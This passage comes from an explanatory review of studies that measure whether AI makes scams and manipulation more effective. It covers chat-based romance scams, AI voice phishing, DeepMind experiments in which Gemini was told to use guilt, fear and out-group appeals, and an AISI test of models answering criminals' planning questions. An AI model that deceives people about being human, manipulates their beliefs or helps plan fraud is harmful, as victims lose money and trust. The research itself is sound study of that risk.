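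The university setting probably affected how participants responded to both requests. Partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a reason to think any app they recommended was safe. The rules also told participants not to send or request links, yet the AI's request came with a shortened link. Some people may have refused because of the rule, while others may have assumed the researchers had approved the exception. The 46% and 18% figures are therefore poor estimates of how often people would install an app for a stranger.

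Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, all for lack of time or interest, according to Gressel and colleagues. If those ten count as refusing both requests, compliance falls to 31% for the AI and 12.5% for the human. The McNemar test gives the same result as before, because it ignores people who gave both partners the same answer. Real scammers also lose people who find the conversation dull, and they deliberately drop those who seldom reply. The 22 who stayed may therefore resemble the targets a scammer would keep, but a scammer's success rate has to include everyone who left.

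Participants also had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that this rule kept them from testing whether the AI would hold a stranger's attention in the first days, when many real targets stop replying. They add that participants often chatted for longer than required.

The human baseline is the most important limitation for measuring uplift. The human partners had six hours of training over two days, plus feedback from the pilot. Gressel and colleagues concede that real scammers have months of practice and, in the compounds, the desperate motivation of forced labour. They call their human result a conservative estimate of what a syndicate could achieve. If so, the AI's lead over professionals would be smaller than its lead over these partners, and might disappear. They are more careful in their conclusion than in their abstract, writing only that language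 models "may match humans in building emotional trust".

Gressel and colleagues argue that their results understate the danger. Their university participants probably know more about technology than the people whom syndicates target, and scammers look for people who seem lonely and unsceptical. Real scams also last much longer. The researchers stopped after a week to limit emotional attachment, though they point out that low-level workers often need to build only enough trust for a manager to take over. These are good reasons to expect higher compliance from real targets, but they don't imply a larger uplift from AI, since a lonely person might also trust a human scammer more readily.

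It is also unclear how completely the AI fooled people. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, arguing that people reinterpreted oddities they had explained away at the time. That is plausible, because participants could compare their two partners, and some were plainly surprised. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," one wrote. But others recalled moments of doubt during the week, and the experiment did not record how strong those doubts were before the reveal.

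Later accounts drop most of these reservations. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-enabled fraud, cites the 46% and 18% as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators. Gaetano's trade-press article, *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (2026), ran under a headline describing bots as 2.5 times as effective. If one more person had installed the human's app, the ratio would have been 2. Both accounts treat the human operators, who were university recruits with six hours of training, as scammers.

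A larger repeat of the experiment would settle several of these points, but it would be slow and would again mean deceiving people for a week. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) avoids both problems by having language models play both the scammer and the victim, with human experts checking the outcomes. Researchers can run such simulations many times to see which tactics a model tries, but they can't use them to measure how often a person would give in.

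### Scams by phone

A scammer on the phone has a few minutes to win someone's trust, which is more than an email allows and far less than a week of chat. In an experiment around Chicago that did not use AI, Yu and colleagues spent about seven weeks contacting older people by letter, email and phone with the same story about suspicious activity on a benefits account. Of the 223 people they emailed, eight (3.6%) clicked the link. Of the 644 they called, 94 (15%) answered and either talked without scepticism or confirmed or gave personal details. Talking to a caller is not the same outcome as clicking a link, and only some participants had a working email address, but the calls revealed vulnerability that a test limited to email would have missed.

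Researchers have also tested phone scams on people at universities. In *Users really do answer telephone scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) tried ten versions on 3,000 people without warning. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson warned 186 participants that a scam call would come within three months, then used one of 27 scripts on each, and many were still deceived. Researchers who want both consent and realism can therefore give notice well in advance without necessarily ruining the test.

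An AI can now conduct the call itself. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) built ViKing, which combines GPT-4 with speech recognition and a synthetic voice to carry out vishing, or phishing by voice. They recruited 240 people online, who had agreed in general to take part in studies involving deception, to play a secretary at a fictitious company. Each received three calls from the AI. Two were innocent, and in the third the AI tried to extract the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number. All of these details were invented.

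In total, 124 participants (52%) gave the information away. The researchers had divided them into four groups of 60 and varied how strongly they warned each group:

| Instructions to the "secretary" | Gave away the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't disclose confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
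| The company has suffered phone attacks and staff must protect its data | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The experiment shows that an AI can conduct a scam call until the target discloses information, and that warnings help but don't solve the problem. It doesn't measure uplift, because no human made the same calls. Role-play also weakens the link to real behaviour, because participants were guarding an imaginary company's secrets and the researchers were paying them to handle its calls.

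Of the 124 people who gave information away, at least 81 said afterwards that they had recognised the caller as an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. An automated caller can pass for a legitimate business system, but in a romance scam, discovering that the partner is an AI would probably end the relationship.

Longer calls succeeded slightly less often. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that the extra time gave people more chance to notice something wrong, but people who refuse or ask for proof also prolong a call, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that time builds trust. The calls also lasted ten minutes at most, which is too short to form anything like the attachment that romance-baiting relies on.

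The largest recent study of AI voices, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might, rising to 36% for a caller posing as a relative in distress. The study also included human voices, and participants rated the best AI voices about as highly. Nobody received a scam call, so the study measures what people predict about themselves, and it counts the undecided as compliant. Other recent work on voice scams has different aims. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) studies whether listeners recognise a synthetic voice, and *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) uses a staged scam call to test AI-generated warnings.

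Heiding and colleagues conclude from the voice study that the main risk at present is cheap automation, not superhuman persuasion. They estimate that a scammer who paid callers American wages would lose about $27 an hour, but would earn $1 to $3 an hour with three of the six AI voice systems. That comparison applies to a criminal hiring in the United States, but the compounds in Southeast Asia use trafficked workers, whom the insiders described as cheaper than AI. The same voice system could therefore make fraud profitable for a gang that pays American wages and raise costs for one that uses trafficked workers.

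## The case for laboratory experiments with small stakes

Covert tests catch people off guard, but they usually record a single act such as a click, and few researchers can repeat a week of simulated friendship with enough people to get a precise answer. Laboratory experiments lack that surprise but give researchers more control. Researchers recruit consenting participants, randomly assign them to an AI persuader or a comparison condition, and measure their opinions before and after. They also keep the whole conversation, so they can look for the techniques the AI used. Participants can then act on their opinions with a small amount of money, because someone who praises an investment may still refuse to put a dollar into it.

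Small-stakes laboratory experiments suit the study of manipulation better than the study of email fraud. Manipulation takes place over several exchanges, and people can change their minds without doing anything a server would log. Akbulut and colleagues argue that an attempt succeeds only if a person's view changes, so they consider tests on simulated people insufficient. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in total, are the main example of the laboratory approach.

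### How the DeepMind experiments worked

Each study covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country (the UK, the US or India). The researchers recruited participants through crowd-working websites, where people do small online tasks for pay, and first asked them for an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, the opinion was about a national issue, such as farm subsidies in India. In the finance studies, participants divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the US) between two invented funds, one steady and the other riskier. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

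About a third of the participants then read six information cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In half of these chats, the researchers gave the model only that goal and told it not to make up facts or deceive anyone. In the other half, they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear.

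The researchers counted two kinds of change in belief. If participants started out neutral or already leaning the way the AI or the cards argued, their belief counted as strengthened when it moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. Someone who began at 40 with an AI arguing for a lower number had to finish at 20 or below. If participants started on the opposite side, their belief counted as flipped when it crossed the midpoint. A shift from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a flip, but a shift from 10 to 45 does not.

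Participants then chose what to do with small sums of money. American policy participants could donate some or all of a $3 bonus to a civic organisation that shared their final view. Finance participants received an extra dollar, which they could keep or stake on the investment strategy they had just chosen. Health participants could trade a fifth of their bonus for three days' supply of their chosen supplement, or all of it for a week's supply. Participants could also sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser at no cost.

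These money choices are truncated harms. Each stops at the decision to give up part of the bonus, and no charity, fund or supplement existed to receive it. Participants learned this in a debriefing with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. They had consented to the study without knowing its purpose. The finance and health participants believed they were testing a new AI platform, and the policy participants believed that local civic groups were partners in the research. The researchers also barred the policy participants from leaving the browser window so that they could not look up the invented charities, although a person facing a real appeal for money can do that in seconds.

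### Large effects on beliefs, smaller ones on money

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. In the finance studies, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the AI that was told to manipulate, and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.963. Among people who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.202. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 4.76. The shares who strengthened their belief were 49% and 17%, so people who talked to the AI were about 2.9 times as likely to do so, not 4.76 times.

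The table compares both versions of the AI with the cards. A value of 1 means no difference, and the range after each value is its 95% interval.

| Outcome | AI's instructions | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Manipulate | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| | Goal only | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
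| Belief flipped | Manipulate | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| | Goal only | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Petition or adviser | Manipulate | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| | Goal only | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Money given up or staked | Manipulate | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
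| | Goal only | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The AI had its strongest effects in finance and its weakest in health, where the version given only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. In all three subjects, the AI told to manipulate changed people's opinions more than it changed what they did with their money. In finance, it raised the share of people who flipped from 35% to 65%, but the share who staked their dollar rose only from 52% to 62%. Donations in the policy studies rose from 12% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance even with more than a thousand people in each group. An experiment that measured only opinions would have made the AI look more powerful than one that asked for money.

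Finance is the only subject with a clear effect on money, and the measure used there is a poor stand-in for being defrauded. Participants understood that the dollar would double if the strategy did well, stay the same if it stagnated and halve if it did badly. If doubling and halving were equally likely, a staked dollar would be worth $1.25 on average, so taking the bet was reasonable. The published definition also counts anyone who staked money on their own final strategy, even if the AI had not recommended it. The result may partly show that a conversation about investing made people more confident in whatever they had decided.

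### What the information cards do to the result

Every odds ratio in the table depends on how well the cards worked. The raw shares, which can be calculated from the paper's appendix, show how much this matters:

| | Cards | AI, goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief strengthened** | | | |
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
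| **Belief flipped** | | | |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI told to manipulate strengthened beliefs less often in finance (49%) than in health (59%), yet its odds ratio relative to the cards was 4.76 in finance and about 1 in health. The finance cards strengthened very few beliefs, so almost any persuader would have compared well with them. The health cards were harder to beat, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may be because they were presented as reviews from a focus group. One review described pain fading within two hours, and such testimonials are a standard way to sell supplements. The finance cards summarised what analysts supposedly thought of each fund. However, the AI flipped the largest share of beliefs in finance even before any comparison with the cards, so the baseline explains only part of the ranking.

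The model also performed differently in health. Participants who interacted with the version given only a goal rated its knowledge there at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that built-in safeguards on medical topics made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the low health figures are weak evidence about a model without those safeguards.

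The comparison included no human persuaders, so it also can't separate the AI's skill from the general benefits of conversation, such as getting one's questions answered.

### Manipulation or persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues' measure of efficacy does not distinguish between an AI that accurately explains why investing in 500 companies is safer than investing in a handful of start-ups and one that frightens people into the same choice. In some of the finance conversations, the AI argued for the safer fund, so a participant who moved money out of the risky fund counts as a success for the manipulator.

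The researchers measured manipulation by having another language model search the AI's replies for eight techniques, including false urgency and turning people against an out-group. They did this only for the policy studies, where they had checked the model's judgements. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Each conversation had at least five replies. If every reply were equally and independently likely to contain a technique, about 84% and 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The true shares are probably lower, since techniques are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

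The counts are also rough, because the judging model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. Its errors could considerably change the percentage for each group, but they are unlikely to explain a more than threefold gap between the groups, since it judged both in the same way.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more change. In the policy studies, the two versions of the AI did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, they differed significantly on three of twelve outcomes, all measures of belief: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources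 of information. This does not show that guilt backfires, because a model may appeal to guilt only after a participant has resisted, which would produce the same pattern even if guilt helped a little.

The experiment would separate manipulation from persuasion more clearly if some participants had interacted with an AI that argued openly for one side using only accurate evidence. The version given only a goal comes close, because it was told not to deceive, but it kept its goal hidden and sometimes manipulated participants anyway. Its success in policy and finance suggests that much of the AI's influence there did not depend on the eight techniques.

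### Differences between countries

Outcomes differed by country on all four measures in every subject. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed significantly from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign up or pay. The British results would have predicted the American results fairly well and the Indian results badly.

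The tests do not establish that the AI manipulates Indians more effectively. The researchers combined all three conditions in each country, so the results include people who only read cards. Indian participants might have given up money more readily regardless of who was asking. Comparing the AI's effect between countries would require a separate odds ratio for each. Indian participants also had different policies and funds, and bonuses in rupees, so nationality was not the only difference between the groups.

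### Use in decisions about releasing a model

Google DeepMind had published some of these results in 2025, in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model's abilities and risks, and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in their public documents about models. The researchers present their method as a way to inform decisions about releasing new models, but they do not propose an odds ratio above which a company should withhold a model.

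Setting such a limit would be hard. An odds ratio of 4.76 against weak cards may be less worrying than 1.5 against a skilled human, and neither ratio measures the damage that would follow. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act bans manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which an ethical experiment must avoid. A developer therefore has to judge how a willingness to risk a dollar would translate into losses large enough to count as significant harm.

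The results also show that a company can't skip most of the expensive work with participants by counting manipulative techniques in a new model's replies, because those techniques didn't reliably predict whether people changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues had raised the possibility of this shortcut, but the results led them to recommend measuring both techniques and outcomes, in the subjects and countries where people will use the model.

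### A securities regulator's simulated investments

Financial regulators want to know specifically whether AI makes fraudulent investments more attractive. Canada's Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) ran an experiment with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that published the details in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (2024). The 2,010 Canadian participants each received $10,000 in simulated money and had to invest all of it in six opportunities on an imitation social media feed, three of them legitimate and three of them scams. The researchers based part of each person's pay on how the investments performed over 12 simulated months.

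One group of 480 was shown conventional scams modelled on real ones and invested an average of $4,361 in them. Another group of 530 was shown versions enhanced with cheap AI tools and invested an average of $5,328. The difference of $967, or 22% (95% interval roughly $640 to $1,290), is very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase appears as 2% in one line of the report, evidently a misprint. The simulation also continued past the point where a click test stops, and after a simulated year the average portfolio was worth $6,485 in the conventional group and $5,373 in the AI group.

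In *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, the OSC summarizes its main finding by saying that AI-enhanced scams "pose significantly more risk to investors". The amounts invested suggest a more modest conclusion. Since half the opportunities were scams and participants had to invest everything, a person choosing at random would have put about $5,000 into scams. People shown the conventional scams put in somewhat less than that, and people shown the AI versions put in slightly more. The AI seems to have removed the signs that put people off, without making the scams much more appealing than legitimate investments.

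All three conventional posts contained grammar and formatting errors that any careful human could have corrected. The AI changes also went well beyond better writing. One scam became a polished video with a testimonial from a supposed expert, and another became an offer of AI-driven trading, which a scammer can make without using any AI. The 22% figure covers all of these changes together, so it doesn't measure how much a language model's prose contributed.

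The breakdown by financial knowledge fits the idea that AI hides warning signs. People who answered all three knowledge questions correctly lost $1,174 less to conventional scams than people who answered none. With AI-enhanced scams, that gap shrank to $410. The groups are small and the researchers treat such breakdowns as leads for further research, but it would be worth testing whether AI takes away an advantage that informed investors now have.

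The Behavioural Insights Team thinks the experiment may understate the danger, because it could not ethically test deepfakes of real people and because real losses are far larger. But larger losses could also make people more careful, and requiring participants to invest probably raised the amounts, since most people would scroll past all six posts on a real feed. Random assignment keeps some of these problems from biasing the comparison between the two groups, but only if AI changes how many people stop scrolling about as much as it changes where they invest once they have stopped.

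These experiments are well suited to testing defences. A third group saw a warning about common features of scams before seeing the AI-enhanced posts, and invested $4,771 in them. A fourth group had a simulated browser tool that labelled suspicious posts, which brought the amount down to $3,682, less than people had invested in the conventional scams. The tool flagged every scam, which a real one would not do. In a separate simulation, the OSC gave people a suggestion for investing a hypothetical $20,000 and told them it came from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using one. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that investors followed the AI's advice about as closely as a human's, which is a concern if the AI tool is fraudulent.

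### Asking people what they would do

The gentlest method is to show people a scam and ask them to judge it. This puts nobody at risk and lets researchers ask why a message worked. But the participants have no money at stake, and they usually know that something is being tested.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, 70 people each rated five emails for suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 5. Half saw AI-written scams based on strangers' social media posts, and the other half saw real phishing emails from an industry database. The AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Participants who saw the AI emails found them slightly less suspicious than harmless messages, which averaged 3.11.

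Both comparisons are biased in the AI's favour. The database contains only emails that someone reported as phishing, so it omits scams that nobody recognised. The harmless messages came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and office correspondence from that era can look odd to an outsider. Participants also judged emails tailored to other people, so they could not notice wrong details about the target's life, which are one of the main reasons tailored scams fail.

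*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), a study at Brigham Young University in Utah, avoided that last problem by tailoring messages to the people who would judge them. Twenty-five volunteers supplied details about their jobs, hobbies and possessions. Each then received 12 scam text messages on slips of paper, six written by GPT-4 and six by cybersecurity students. The volunteers ranked their messages and marked the point above which they would have clicked. They said they would click on 28.0% of the AI messages and 21.3% of the human ones.

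That is 42 messages against 32, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.18). The odds ratio is 1.43, with an interval from 0.85 to 2.45, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest advantage for the students to a large one for the AI. The average ranks were almost identical. The subject of the message mattered more than its author. People said they would click on 38% of messages about their job, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about something they had posted about online.

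Two years later, the local press reported much stronger findings. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* stated that AI matched or beat humans "in 80% of cases". The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) attributes the same claim to Jerson Francia, the study's first author, so the mistake did not begin with journalists. The number comes from a further analysis in which Francia and colleagues estimated an 80.3% probability that the AI had any advantage over the students, however small. They estimated only a 19.9% probability that the AI raised the odds of a click by more than half. KSL also wrote that AI messages "fooled people about 28% of the time", although the volunteers had only said what they would do.

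The KSL article also reports that mentioning a coworker makes a click 2.3 times more likely. That figure probably comes from the same group's later survey, *Engineered Persuasion*, in which 180 American workers judged 1,436 AI-written emails, each with one of four levels of detail about their jobs. They said they would open the link in 31.9% of the emails that mentioned only the workplace, 36.4% and 36.3% of those at the middle levels, and 43.0% of those that also named a coworker and a shared project. The odds ratio between the highest and lowest levels is 2.29, but 43.0% is only 1.35 times 31.9%. Because AI wrote every email, the survey measures the value of personal detail but not whether a human would have used that detail better.

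The researchers disclosed everything in advance because a covert version would have meant sending deceptive emails about real colleagues and projects into real workplaces. With disclosure, they can compare levels of detail, but they warn that they cannot tell how many people would click in practice. They also learned the workers' reasons. A third of the comments about personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant, who never wrote lesson plans, objected to a request for them.

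The source of the details may explain why more detail helped in the survey but not in the field experiment at TU Braunschweig, where people with the longest online profiles were the least likely to click on tailored emails. The American workers in the survey had typed in their own job details, so the AI started with accurate information. At Braunschweig, the AI had to work out from web pages what was true and relevant, as a criminal's software would.

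## The case for measuring attackers and losses instead

The experiments described so far all observe the targets. Some economists of cybercrime and security researchers would rather observe the criminals. A higher click rate is worth nothing to a criminal who can't turn the extra clicks into money, so these researchers would start with whatever limits criminals' income today and ask whether AI relaxes that limit. This is a question about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what criminals can already do with search engines, templates and hired help. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, who argue that tests of what a model can do may misjudge the danger if they ignore costs, barriers to entry and scale.

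### Money mules and wasted conversations

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research think criminals have more stolen bank passwords than they can use. They explain in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2016) that a thief with a password can move money out of an account, but American banks can reverse most such transfers, and federal rules make the bank refund a customer who promptly reports an unauthorised one. The thief therefore recruits a money mule, who receives the stolen money and forwards it in a way that nobody can reverse, such as a wire transfer abroad.

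Suppose a thief sends $100 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 as commission and wires the other $90 to the thief. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $100 and takes it back from the mule. The victim has lost nothing, the thief has gained $90 and the mule has lost $90. Mules are hard to recruit, and each lasts only until a victim notices the missing money.

Florêncio and Herley believe this shortage explains why stolen credentials sold for only about 5% of the money they gave access to. It could also explain why phishers aimed 40% of their fake sites at PayPal, where paying strangers is easy, and less than 1% of their attacks at four investment firms that managed far more money. These figures date from 2010 or earlier. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), they call emptying accounts "extremely hard" and conclude that slightly reducing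 the number of stolen accounts would not reduce fraud. By the same reasoning, an AI that collected more passwords would not increase fraud, because there are already more stolen accounts than thieves can empty.

The argument fits stolen passwords better than it fits romance-baiting. Victims of romance-baiting send the money themselves, often in cryptocurrency, so the criminals don't need a mule to get it out of the account, although they still have to launder it. In such scams the scarce resource is more likely to be labour, which Herley (2012) examines in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*. The emails he discusses promise a share of a hidden fortune, and most people recognise them as scams at once. Sending them costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and the scammer wastes that effort if the person backs out. Herley argues that an absurd story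 helps the scammer by putting off everyone except the people most likely to pay.

Suppose corresponding with each person who replies costs a scammer $20 in labour, and each victim pays $2,000. An absurd email draws 100 replies and five victims, for a profit of $8,000. A plausible email draws 1,000 replies and ten victims, but the labour costs $20,000 and the profit is zero. The plausible email would look ten times as effective in a study that counted replies, and twice as effective in one that counted victims.

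In Herley's model, answering everyone is profitable only if the share of people who will eventually pay is greater than C / (G + C), where C is the cost of a failed attempt and G is the net gain from a successful one. In the example, C is $20 and G is $1,980, so the threshold is 1%, which equals the share of payers among those who answered the plausible email.

AI could change this result without being more persuasive. If a chatbot cut the cost of each correspondence to $1, the threshold would fall to 0.05%. The plausible email would then earn $19,000 and the absurd one $9,900. Herley's model is therefore a reason to measure criminals' costs, but not to expect AI to make little difference. A click test would miss the change because the emails and replies would be the same.

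### Testing what AI gives an attacker

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial in which novices attempt an attacker's tasks, some with AI and others with ordinary tools. Few such trials exist for fraud. *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (Mishra and Varshney, 2025) describes a small one in which novices with a chatbot completed more phishing tasks, and worked faster, than novices with only the usual internet resources. Such trials can establish whether AI helps a beginner prepare an attack, but the beginner may still be unable to collect the money.

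Mai and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the models without human novices. With help from police and policy experts, they wrote several series of 12 questions that a criminal might ask while planning a romance scam, an impersonation of a chief executive or an identity theft. Each series ran from early planning to reaching more targets. The researchers put the questions to 14 models, and another model gave each answer two scores from 1 to 6, one for how ready it was for use in a crime and one for how far it went beyond what a web search would provide.

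Of the 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 for readiness, meaning the model refused or gave generic information. On the comparison with a web search, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Only 5.6% of answers contained material a criminal could use immediately. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models give "relatively minimal uplift" through information unless the user makes extensive efforts to bypass their safeguards.

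That conclusion has several limits. Nobody tried to commit a simulated fraud with the answers. Nobody ran the web searches either, so the baseline was the experts' judgement of what a search would find, which Mai and colleagues list among their limitations. The scores also combine what the models couldn't do with what they declined to do. The two models without the usual safeguards gave immediately usable material in 22.5% of cases. The study covered only text, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

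It also measured help with planning a crime more than help with the daily work of committing one. The scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed could save many hours of writing and translating by using ChatGPT, even if they learned nothing new from it.

### The claim of 50 times the profit

Cost models estimate what those hours are worth. In their spear-phishing preprint, Heiding and colleagues state that AI increases the profitability of phishing "by up to 50 times for larger audiences". Their model calculates profit per hour of a criminal's time:

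profit per hour = (p × q × m − f) / t − w

Here p is the chance that the target clicks, q is the share of clicks that lead to a payment, and m is the size of the payment. Each email costs f to send and takes t hours, and w is the hourly wage the criminal could earn in an ordinary job.

The click rates, 53.8% for AI and 54.2% for human experts, come from their experiment. The model allows one minute and a sending cost of five cents for each AI email, and 30 minutes and one cent for each expert email. The $136 payment comes from an industry estimate. The wage is either the American average of $34.55 an hour or the Russian average of $5.47.

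Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to a payment, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing. Industry rates ranged from 0.6% (real estate) to 7.9% (food and drink), with a median of 2.35%. At the median, an AI email brings in 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72, which leaves $1.67 after sending costs. An attacker sending sixty emails an hour earns about $100, roughly $66 more than the American hourly wage.

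| Clicks that lead to payment | AI, US wage | Experts, US wage | AI, Russian wage | Experts, Russian wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$11.2 | −$33.7 | $17.9 | −$4.6 |
| 2.35% | $65.7 | −$31.1 | $94.8 | −$2.0 |
| 7.9% | $309.6 | −$22.9 | $338.6 | $6.1 |

The conversion rate largely determines the results. At American wages, AI phishing loses money if fewer than about 0.86% of clicks lead to a payment, and the lowest borrowed rate is below that. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the AI tool costs $16,120. At Russian wages, a criminal would have to target 2,859 people to recover that sum at the highest conversion rate, but 54,123 at the lowest.

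The 50-fold figure depends even more heavily on this assumption. AI and experts both make a profit in only one of the six combinations of wage and conversion rate. The ratio there is about 55 ($338.6 divided by $6.1), which is probably where the claim comes from. This ratio mainly reflects how close the experts are to breaking even. At a conversion rate of 4%, the same formula gives about 400, because the experts earn only about 40 cents an hour. At 3.5%, the experts lose money and the ratio has no meaning.

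In the economic model, AI earns about 30 times as much per hour as the experts before wages are subtracted, because the experts take 30 minutes to write each email, 30 times as long as AI. But in the experiment, the experts wrote one email for everyone in their group. Thirty minutes is closer to the 34 that the researchers needed, on average, to research and write a tailored email for each of four targets. The model therefore combines the time needed for tailored emails with the click rate of a shared one. If the experts had spread 30 minutes over their 24 recipients, they would have earned about $274 an hour in the most favourable case, compared with AI's $339. Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to do worse with a larger and more varied audience, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

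The model also leaves out the time a criminal spends after the click, so Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high. The omission favours AI because it produces far more clicks per hour for the criminal to follow up. If each click needed five minutes of a criminal's attention, AI's advantage in the most favourable case would fall from about 55 times to 17. With the 10.4% click rate that AI-tailored emails achieved at Braunschweig, the model's $65.7 profit at American wages and median conversion would become a loss of about $18.

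Despite these objections, if AI can write emails as effective as hand-tailored ones in a fraction of the time, it lowers the cost of finding each victim, whatever the conversion rate. But we can't tell from the model how much more criminals would earn, because nobody has measured how often clicks on their emails lead to payments.

### What criminals write and what developers detect

Researchers can also study what criminals do with AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 AI-related threads from open cybercrime forums, started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely, and later extended the study to July 2026.

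Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly helped people who could already program. Novices gained little, partly because the forums already offer ready-made scripts for most crimes. They argue that technical skill matters less to a criminal business than administration, dealing with customers and cashing out, and they found no market for AI tools to automate such work. Forum members widely adopted Claude for ordinary programming from January 2026. Many then announced that they had finished a project and complained that they couldn't make money from it.

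AI was more useful for running social media bots, filling spam websites and writing the opening messages of scams. Some romance scammers also used it for chats, cloned voices and fake video. But forum members complained that more competition had driven down returns and that potential victims had become warier. Some believed they were losing victims to companion chatbots. If these complaints are accurate, a test that sends one scam to each person will overstate what criminals gain when thousands of them adopt the same tool and compete for the same victims.

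Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic, but their evidence comes from forums that anyone can join, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that successful methods usually lead to a trade in tools and guides, which they would have expected to see. That reply is convincing for small-time criminals. It is less convincing for the scam compounds, which train their own staff and have no need to sell their methods on a forum, so the study is weakest on the organisations behind some of the largest losses.

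AI developers can observe some misuse directly, because they can see what their users ask for. Mai and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of people using AI to get remote jobs under false identities, profile victims and write phishing messages. But a developer can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, so these reports would miss the attacker Czybik and colleagues imagined, who runs open models on private hardware.

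Hughes and colleagues add that AI companies and security firms generally don't publish the data behind their reports. They also warn that the security industry has an incentive to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend. Even a complete list of criminal users would not measure uplift, because some of them would have stolen just as much without AI.

### Complaints and losses

Loss statistics measure the harm itself. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans filed 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of that, up from $4.9 billion in 2024.

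| Type of complaint | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
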